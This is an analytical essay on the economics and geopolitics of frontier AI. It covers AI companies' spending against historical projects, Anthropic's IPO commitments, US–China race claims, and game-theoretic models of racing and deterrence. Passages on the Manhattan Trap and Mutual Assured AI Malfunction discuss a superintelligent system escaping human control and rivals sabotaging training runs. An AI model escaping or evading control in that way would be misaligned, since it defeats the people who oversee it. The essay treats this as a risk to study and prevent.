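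The genome race shows that competition between a government programme and a private company can force the programme to hurry and restrain the company without regulation. But nobody feared that a finished genome sequence would escape human control, and no government has a comparable public competitor in frontier AI. Companies that publish their models for anyone to download put some of the same competitive pressure on those that sell access.

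### What the state controls now

Tooze traces private leadership in AI to the decades after the Cold War, when research budgets moved from governments to companies. This shift explains how AI companies came to choose their own goals. It also leaves the US government with less control over them than the Admiralty had over its suppliers, because an arms maker that lost the navy's business had few other customers, whereas AI companies can sell to businesses. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage.

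Anthropic has used this freedom to keep restrictions on its models. According to the Hindustan Times, it is in a dispute with the Department of Defense because it refused to remove them, citing the risk of mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Coventry Ordnance Works could hardly have restricted how the Admiralty used its guns. Whether this independence is reassuring depends partly on whether one trusts the company or the government more.

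Private parties also hold the voting power at Anthropic. Its seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the co-founders or the Trust, and the government has no comparable share.

The state still has considerable power: it can pass laws, block chip exports, or refuse to buy from AI companies. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its most advanced models for several weeks. When it restored them, it said it was working more closely with the US government on testing before release. Officials can also influence data centres' access to electricity. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI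 Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

In the 1840s, a British railway company generally needed an Act of Parliament for each new line, because it had to be able to force landowners to sell. An American AI company needs no equivalent permission to train a new model.

### How large is the spending?

Private money has paid for projects on this scale before. The usual comparisons mix different kinds of figures, so the table gives the base for each percentage.

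Deborah Stine compared the Manhattan Project with the Apollo Moon landings in a 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service. Brookings, a Washington research institute, added up the cost of American nuclear weapons in *Atomic Audit* (1998). The railway figure comes from *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, and the telecoms figure from USTelecom, an industry association. For AI, the *Financial Times* totalled the spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta after their first-quarter results.

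| Effort | Spending | Share and denominator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About $2 billion in total, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars | 0.4% of US GDP in the peak year | Stine |
| Apollo | About $98 billion in 2008 dollars over 14 years | 0.4% of US GDP in the peak year | Stine |
| US nuclear weapons, 1940–1996 | About $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars | About 11% of all federal spending over the period | Brookings |
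| British railways | More than £40 million in 1847 | About 7% of British GDP in that year | Odlyzko |
| US telecoms | About $118 billion in 2000 | About 1.2% of US GDP in that year | USTelecom, divided by GDP |
| Four largest AI spenders | About $725 billion planned for 2026 | About 2.3% of US GDP in that year | *Financial Times*, divided by GDP |

The last percentage, about 2.3%, is $725 billion divided by American GDP in 2026, which is roughly $32 trillion. Amazon and Alphabet raised their spending plans later in the year, so the true share is probably a little higher.

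On these figures, the four companies plan to spend nearly six times the share of the economy that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took in its peak year. Those are the two government programmes most often compared with AI spending. The planned share is also nearly twice what telecoms companies spent at their height. But in 1847 British railway companies spent about three times the planned share, so AI spending is not a record for a private investment boom.

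The comparison depends on the period chosen. Dividing the Manhattan Project's whole cost of $2 billion by American GDP in 1945, about $228 billion, gives 0.9%, more than twice the share it took in its peak year. The Brookings total of $5.5 trillion is much larger than the $725 billion the four companies plan to spend in 2026, but it covers 57 years. It averages about $96 billion a year in 1996 dollars, or very roughly $200 billion in today's money, which is less than a third of the companies' planned spending.

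The share also depends on which economy the spending is measured against. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta build data centres in many countries, whereas American taxpayers paid for Apollo. Measured against world GDP of roughly $120 trillion, the same $725 billion falls to 0.6%. American GDP is the better denominator for a comparison with American programmes, but it exaggerates the burden on the American economy. However, the total leaves out every Chinese company and many smaller builders of data centres, so it understates worldwide spending.

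A larger difficulty is that much of this spending is not research. The four companies' budgets also cover ordinary cloud computing, online shopping and advertising. Even a company that works only on AI uses the same chips to develop new models and to answer customers' questions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. The article estimates that training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models took at least $5.93 billion, or about two thirds of the total. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, which is more than the $8.95 billion reported for all computing, so the $5.93 billion estimate is probably safer.

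At that rate, Anthropic's research computing would cost about $12 billion a year, or 0.04% of American GDP, a tenth of the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. This somewhat understates spending on AI research, because it leaves out salaries and covers only one of several developers. The Manhattan Project's total should include the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which took most of its money, while very little went to Los Alamos. As a share of GDP, the AI construction boom is far larger than the Manhattan Project was, but no single company's research is yet.

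### Who loses if demand fails?

If the atomic bomb had not worked, the government would have lost the money. DuPont had promised its expertise and could claim back its costs. The AI companies have instead promised to pay for computing years before they know how much of it their customers will want.

Anthropic's spending commitments are the easiest to examine because it had to disclose them before selling shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company's amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) adds that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

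Other published totals range from $518 billion to $807 billion. Some come from earlier drafts, and some combine firm commitments with spending that may never happen. The official total is also partly conditional. In the previous version of the filing, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total depended on conditions such as financing, buildings and regulatory approval, or was subject to rights to end the contract, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). None of these sums should be added to the $725 billion above, because Anthropic's payments to Amazon and Google help pay for data centres that those companies have already counted.

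Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay even for computing it doesn't use. It has to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and must pay any shortfall, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Its agreements with Google and Microsoft also set minimum payments regardless of use. Its agreement with SpaceX's AI business is larger, at up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 either side can end it with 90 days' notice. If demand fell suddenly after that, Anthropic would still owe Amazon the full minimum, but it could end the SpaceX agreement, which might leave SpaceX with the chips.

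Anthropic's customers have committed to much less. In June 2026 they had contracted for about $10.8 billion of work they had not yet received, and many can cut back or leave at short notice. The company is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would shift some of the risk to them.

Anthropic is in no immediate financial danger. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share offering and a private sale of shares to its suppliers raised a further $107.3 billion. Together, these cover the first year's commitments more than three times. The newsletter thezvi argues for calm, noting that by June Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had nearly all of it. Most of Anthropic's reported $104 billion loss for the first nine months of 2026 is an accounting charge that arose because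 it had become more valuable.

Anthropic's computing commitments will be harder to meet after September 2027. From then until the end of 2030, they average at least $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, so it has to grow by more than 70% to cover computing, before the company pays its staff. Revenue has grown far faster than that so far, but Anthropic has told investors to expect growth to slow, and shareholders will bear the first losses if revenue falls short.

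Several of Anthropic's suppliers have also invested in it, so they would lose both an investment and a customer if it collapsed. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and Nvidia, Broadcom, Microsoft and AMD were among the buyers in the $26 billion private sale.

Broadcom has also taken on risk by guaranteeing some of Anthropic's lease financing. In October several banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that would buy $63 billion of chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the equipment will be sold, and Broadcom has promised to make up any gap between the sale price and 72.5% of the debt, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom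 would pay $14 billion to reach the guaranteed $29 billion, and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion. The equipment could easily sell for a low price, because these chips suit fewer customers than Nvidia's and many owners might be selling at once. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, warns that such guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system.

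Less is public about OpenAI, whose filing for a share offering is confidential. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, including contracts reported at about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. OpenAI later gave investors a lower target for computing spending. Oracle is especially exposed because it has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI and would still owe its lenders if OpenAI could not pay. Microsoft has more cash and many more customers who could use the same machines.

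Investors lost heavily when earlier booms ended. British railway shares lost roughly two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. American telecoms investment fell by about half between 2000 and 2003, and the telephone company WorldCom went bankrupt. But the railway lines carried passengers for generations, and other firms later bought unused fibre-optic cable cheaply. AI chips age much faster than railway lines or cable, and the leases on Anthropic's Broadcom equipment last only five years. The buildings and power connections would keep their value for longer, but a collapse in AI spending could still leave investors with less to salvage than the railway collapse did.

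The public could still have to pay some of the bill. Anthropic has promised to cover the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its own data centres, but is still working out what to do about capacity it leases from others. When OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing, Altman replied that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. But the government, not Altman, would decide what to do if the banks and suppliers behind several AI companies were failing at the same time.

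## Is there a race, and does it resemble earlier ones?

AI companies commit to spending on this scale partly because each fears that a rival will get ahead if it holds back, and American officials say much the same about China. People call both situations a race, but the word has two meanings. In an arms race, rival states build up weapons in response to one another, which can go on for decades because either side can always add more. In a technology race, rivals compete to be first to reach a technical capability, whether or not it is a weapon, and the race can end when one of them succeeds. Both kinds require a rival who is also trying, and governments have been wrong before about whether they had one.

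### The German bomb programme

The Allies had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and the German army began a uranium project within weeks of the outbreak of war. Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, worked on the project. From 1940 Germany also controlled a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need.

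For most of the Manhattan Project, the Allies were racing a German programme that had stalled. By early 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it handed most of the work to a civilian research council. In June Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who paid for modest research on reactors but did not order a crash programme. Heisenberg's group was still trying to start a chain reaction in a cave at Haigerloch in the spring of 1945, and never managed it.

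They didn't know this because both sides kept their work secret. An American intelligence mission called Alsos followed the advancing armies to question German physicists and seize their papers. In Strasbourg in November 1944, nearly two and a half years after Speer made his decision, it found documents showing that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the British bomb effort because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He moved to Los Alamos in early 1944, and later recalled hearing General Groves say over dinner that March that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and Rotblat asked to go home. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet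 Union, and he left on Christmas Eve after agreeing not to tell his colleagues why.

In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat explained why other scientists stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some shared his doubts but worried about their careers. None of these reasons depended on Germany. The Allies deserve credit for checking whether Germany was still in the race, but nobody had decided beforehand what to do if it wasn't.

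### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies then tried to forecast how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets would soon have.

| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| US intelligence, August 1958 | 100 by 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
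| Air Force, August 1960 | About 200 by mid-1961 |
| CIA, August 1960 | About 150 by mid-1961 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | About 50 by mid-1961 |
| US intelligence, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in service |
| Usual count today for 1961 | 4 launchers in service |

The 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could produce, but many people took it as a forecast of what it would produce. The British had made much the same mistake in 1909, when they treated the German factory capacity that Mulliner had warned them about as a guide to German plans. Self-interest probably played a part too. The Air Force stood to get most of the new American missiles and gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money and gave the lowest. Even the Army and Navy's figure was more than ten times too high. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made matters worse by boasting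 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

The mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in long-range missiles helped to drive the arms race between them. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. During his first year as president, satellite photographs showed that the United States was well ahead, but he expanded the American force anyway. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his weakness in long-range ones. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

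### The space race

In April 1961, a week after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". The Soviet Union had better rockets, so his advisers looked for a goal that would need a much larger rocket than either side had. In May Kennedy announced that Americans would land a man on the Moon and bring him home before the end of the decade.

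Kennedy's goal of landing a man on the Moon by the end of the 1960s gave the race a public finish line and a date, and hundreds of millions of people watched the landing in July 1969. The prize was mostly prestige. In 1962 Kennedy privately told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" and that the spending was meant to beat the Soviets. At its peak, Apollo took as large a share of the American economy as the Manhattan Project had, but losing would have been an embarrassment, and neither country had to fear that the other would use the Moon to conquer it.

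For the first three years of the Moon race, the Americans were again racing alone, because the Soviet leadership did not commit to landing a man on the Moon until August 1964. The Soviets then raced in secret. Their giant Moon rocket failed on all four test flights, and Soviet officials maintained until the late 1980s that they had never been in the race. A country's public silence is therefore weak evidence that it is not racing. American satellites photographed the launch pads years before Soviet officials admitted anything, so construction was better evidence of a Soviet Moon programme than public statements were.

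The United States and the Soviet Union could also cooperate while they competed. Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon in September 1963, and in 1967 both governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit.

### Who is racing in AI?

The leading American companies are competing with each other. They sell similar products, recruit from the same small group of researchers and publish scores comparing their models with their rivals'. Each knows that the others are competing, whereas the Allies had to guess whether Germany was building an atomic bomb. But there is no agreed point at which one of them wins, and the lead may change from one month to the next.

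It is less clear that the United States and China are racing each other to superintelligence. American officials describe a race, but Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or "SI". So when the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November 2026 that there was an "SI race" and "we must stay ahead", he may not have meant a race to superintelligence in the usual sense. Trump told reporters the same day that "whoever wins SI wins", but did not explain what winning would mean.

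Bessent gave a more definite reason for staying ahead, saying that AI-based cyberattacks came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This is arms-race reasoning, because each improvement in attack requires another in defence, with no set end point.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and actions do not clearly suggest that it means to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those who tell it probably believe it. But much of the lobbying comes from technology companies,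 whose position resembles that of the Air Force in 1960. They know more about AI than most legislators, and they gain if the government treats regulation as helping China.

Chinese policy and spending support this view. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was mainly about getting AI used in factories, hospitals and offices. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI investors, announced in February 2025 that it would spend about $53 billion over three years on AI and cloud computing. It has since said it will spend more, but the original sum is less than the four largest American spenders together planned to spend in an average month of 2026.

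Other evidence suggests that there is a race. Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence as the company's final goal, and the founder of DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, has said he is aiming for AGI. China's armed forces want AI that speeds up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does, according to Kitsch Liao, an Atlantic Council analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Low spending may reflect American export controls on chips more than Chinese intentions.

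Even the chip trade is ambiguous evidence of a race. Washington allows China to buy Nvidia's H200, a good AI chip but not the best, under licence. Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government preparing for a race would want its own chips, but so would any government that had seen the United States cut off supplies. The licences also fit poorly with the American account, since a country that believed it was racing for its survival would be unlikely to sell its rival the equipment.

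There is good evidence that Chinese companies are competing hard, and that both China and the United States want better military AI. The evidence for a Chinese state programme to reach superintelligence first is weak. Such a programme would need enormous data centres, which would be hard to hide, so their apparent absence is stronger evidence against a programme than Beijing's silence is. Rendall and colleagues warn that this could change if China came to believe that the United States was racing.

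### Why a race can make developers less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how competition affects safety in a simple mathematical model. It has four rules:

1. Each team has some ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
2. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
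3. The winner's safety is the chance that all goes well. If the winner chose 0.6, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that hurts everyone. The losers' precautions make no difference.
4. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. A rival's safe victory falls somewhere between, depending on "enmity". At enmity 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe.

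Suppose team A has an ability of 1.5 and team B 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.5, and winning would then be worth nearly 0.5 to B. Losing would be worth only 0.4, because B would have an 80% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5. So B would cut its precautions and win, with a risk of catastrophe slightly over 50%.

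A can anticipate this. If it lowers its own safety to 0.6, its score rises to 0.9, and B would have to cut its safety below 0.3 to win. Winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.3, so B has no reason to cut further. A wins, and the risk is 40%. In general, the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead of 0.3 but an enmity of 1, the risk rises to 70%. If enmity is 0.3 or lower, A can take every precaution and still win.

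More rivals usually raise the risk because they shorten the leader's lead. The table shows the average risk when enmity is 1 and each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | No team knows any abilities, even its own | Every team knows all the abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |

An extra team does no harm if enmity is so low that every team takes full precautions. It can even help if each team knows only its own ability and hardly minds losing, because the winner among more teams will probably be more capable and can take more precautions and still win.

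More surprisingly, *Racing to the precipice* presents greater knowledge of teams' abilities as generally dangerous. A team that knows nothing about abilities has to weigh a better chance of winning against a greater chance that its victory ends in disaster, so it keeps some precautions. Once teams know that they are nearly level, the leader has to drop almost all of its precautions to stay in front. Wide leads allow more care, but they are less common than narrow ones. Under the same equations, however, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 face an average risk of 56% when each knows only its own ability and 42% when each also knows the other's.

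AI companies know roughly where they stand because they can test a rival's model the day it goes on sale. They can't easily avoid knowing this, but they can reduce the enmity between them. OpenAI tried to do this by promising in its Charter to assist a careful rival. Politicians increase that enmity when they say that whoever wins AI wins everything.

The percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The model has one winner and one chance, and every precaution slows development. Real companies can learn from smaller accidents, and they can lose customers by releasing a carelessly made product. A government could also require the same precautions of everyone, so that nobody gained by skipping them, but this is much harder to arrange between countries.

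### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a military advantage decisive enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. The second is that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds both beliefs should be afraid to race, though they do not argue for either belief.

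Their first reason is that an American project could provoke a war. If superintelligence could make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope that the fighting stayed limited. The United States could avoid this danger only if China did not understand the threat, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that governments understand what is at stake, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. If China expected to win, the United States could not be confident of winning.

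They also argue that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could, if it escaped control, defeat the country that built it. Rivals could keep up with slow progress, so a decisive advantage requires a very sudden leap in ability, which leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

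From this they conclude that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 3, both racing 1, and holding back while the other races 0. A country then does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections could raise that probability even if the two countries dislike each other.

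The argument is convincing against someone who holds both beliefs, but it is weak on inspection. Katzke and Futerman assume that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and largely separate from the rest of the economy. In 2026 the leading companies train their most advanced models in data centres that also serve paying customers, and they sell those models to ordinary businesses. An inspector could count the chips without knowing what they were for. Rendall and colleagues add that, in the long run, better algorithms may let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If neither side could check the other, a government might reasonably put the chance of Chinese restraint below 50% and decide to race.

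The trap also does not apply to a government that expects only a gradual advantage. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that most American policymakers wanted a general technological lead over China, which is a less dangerous aim and does not require rushing to build superintelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that rivals might attack each other's AI projects, but hope the threat of such attacks would keep the peace. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang later joined Meta. They model their proposed deterrent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate.

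In their account, a state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would begin by spying on the rival and covertly sabotaging its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or bomb the data centres. Knowing this, neither side would make the bid. They think the great powers are already in roughly this position, and want them to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities. Otherwise, they worry, officials afraid of falling behind might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

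Sabotage is hard to time because it would have to come before the danger was obvious, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that nobody could miss. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. A government could attack a harmless product, or wait for proof until it was too late. The researchers also find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed country over activity that looked harmless, though either might take the risk if it saw an intelligence explosion under way.

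Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges used to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them and continued enrichment. A delay of some months would matter a great deal in a close race, but the victim would then have good reason to hide its next project better.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that a threat can work without being certain. A company might hesitate to put tens of billions of dollars into a building that a foreign power could disable. But such a threat works best if both governments recognise the same limit, and they would have to talk to set one.

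### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, they announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They used different names for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calling it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

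In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the talks to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said that they should have "no illusions" about their differences. Six days later his government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

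Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide over life and death") reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account said the technology should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would check compliance. Human involvement could mean approving a whole operation or approving each strike, which are very different.

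Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding Bessent described covers more kinds of military action but is less precise.

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, saying the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when they would be negotiated. The announcement was still a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. He told Fox News he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

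None of this commits either country to slow down, and Bessent said explicitly that the competition would continue. The Cold War suggests that rivals can reduce some dangers anyway. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, while continuing to build missiles. Rendall and colleagues cite permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared information about them with the Soviet Union because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

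For the same reason, they think countries should share ways of keeping AI under control. A government could help a rival test its models more safely without telling it how to build better ones, although in AI the two kinds of knowledge can overlap. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a modest start. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

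## What do these claims tell investors?

A government that wants to know whether a rival is racing can photograph its launch pads or look for its data centres. An investor deciding whether to buy shares in an AI company has less evidence, and much of it comes from the company itself. How much a company's statement proves depends largely on how much the company would lose if the statement were untrue.

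### Costly signals and cheap talk

A costly signal is an act that shows intent because it requires a sacrifice that someone without that intent would not make. Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice, so it proves little by itself. The economist Michael Spence explained the difference in 1973 with the example of education. Employers can take a degree as evidence that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful, as long as able people find degrees much easier to earn.

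Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors would pay $10 billion more for an AI company if they knew it was careful. Publishing a promise to put safety first costs nothing, so careful and careless companies both do it and investors learn nothing. But suppose a company can also let outside inspectors block any model that fails their tests. This would cost a careful company only $4 billion in lost sales, because the inspectors would rarely block its models, but it would cost a careless company $15 billion. The careful company would gain $6 billion overall by accepting inspectors and the careless one would lose $5 billion, so only the careful company would accept, and investors could tell them apart.

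Accepting inspectors signals that a company is careful because it costs a careless company more. The signal can stop working if the reward changes. If investors would pay $20 billion extra for a careful company, the careless one would accept inspectors too, and if they would pay only $3 billion extra, neither company would.

OpenAI has given its investors both kinds of message. In a notice, it advised prospective investors in its for-profit arm to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. OpenAI gave up very little by saying this, since investors kept their right to a return. Its cap on that return looks more like a costly signal. In 2019 OpenAI said its first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to its non-profit parent.

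The limit was a real sacrifice for founders who expected AGI to produce vast profits, but those who privately thought AGI was a fantasy would have given up almost nothing, because very few investments ever return that much. OpenAI removed the limit in 2025, when it reorganised and gave its investors ordinary shares. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, ended up with a stake valued at about $135 billion.

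### How a promise becomes a requirement

Even a promise that proves little can attract a lot of money. Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist, described how this happens in his 1993 thesis *Promising Technology*. In outline:

1. Someone promises that a technology will do something valuable.
2. Other people repeat the promise, and some of them put money into it.
3. Companies that doubt the promise begin to worry about being left behind if it is true, so they invest as well.
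4. Their spending then looks like further evidence for the promise, which makes it harder still for anyone to stay out.

Van Lente and Arie Rip traced this process in membrane technology, the use of thin films to separate liquids or gases. Researchers who had been working on different kinds of filter began to use the same name for their work and make the same promise about it, and governments and companies then funded it as a single field. Japan's Fifth Generation plan similarly helped persuade the United States to fund its own programme in the 1980s.

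Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente reviewed this research in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). They stress that expectations have practical effects before a technology exists, because people use them to raise money, divide up work and justify what they are doing. They also discuss evidence that researchers are often less certain about a new technology than people further from the laboratory, because researchers see the difficulties every day. Frontier AI doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since some of the most confident expectations come from the people running the laboratories, though they also have to raise the money.

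Anthropic describes something like van Lente's third step in its own business. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company told investors a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was "inherent to remaining at the frontier". If Anthropic paused, customers could move to a rival's newer model. Its enormous computing commitments make sense only if it expects to keep up.

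For an investor, this means that spending by several AI companies is weaker evidence than it looks. Their agreement would be strong evidence if four companies had each studied the matter separately and decided to spend. But if three of them are spending mainly because the fourth is, the investor learns little beyond what the fourth believes.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), must give investors a prospectus. The prospectus is part of a filing called Form S-1 and lists risk factors, which are things that could harm the investment. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Reuters saw a draft in September, and Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October. On 18 November it sold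 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest IPO on record, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a letter from Anthropic's founders to prospective shareholders. They wrote that to build AI is to "harness cognition itself", and that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, Anthropic told investors to expect what it calls Powerful AI, which "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" and work for weeks with little supervision. This is close to the definition Amodei gave in his January essay.

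Anthropic expected AI to transform the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity or the internet, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Wang and Soni, also writing for Reuters about the September draft, reported the weaker claim that AI's potential was on a par with industrialisation and electricity. In the public version, Anthropic predicted economic disruption like that from previous technologies "but greater in magnitude", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

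Even if AI turns out to be bigger than electricity, Anthropic's shares could be a poor investment. Electricity changed the whole economy, but much of the benefit went to the factories and households that used it, and regulators limited what power companies could charge. Shareholders need Anthropic to keep a good part of the value it creates, and competition or regulation could prevent that.

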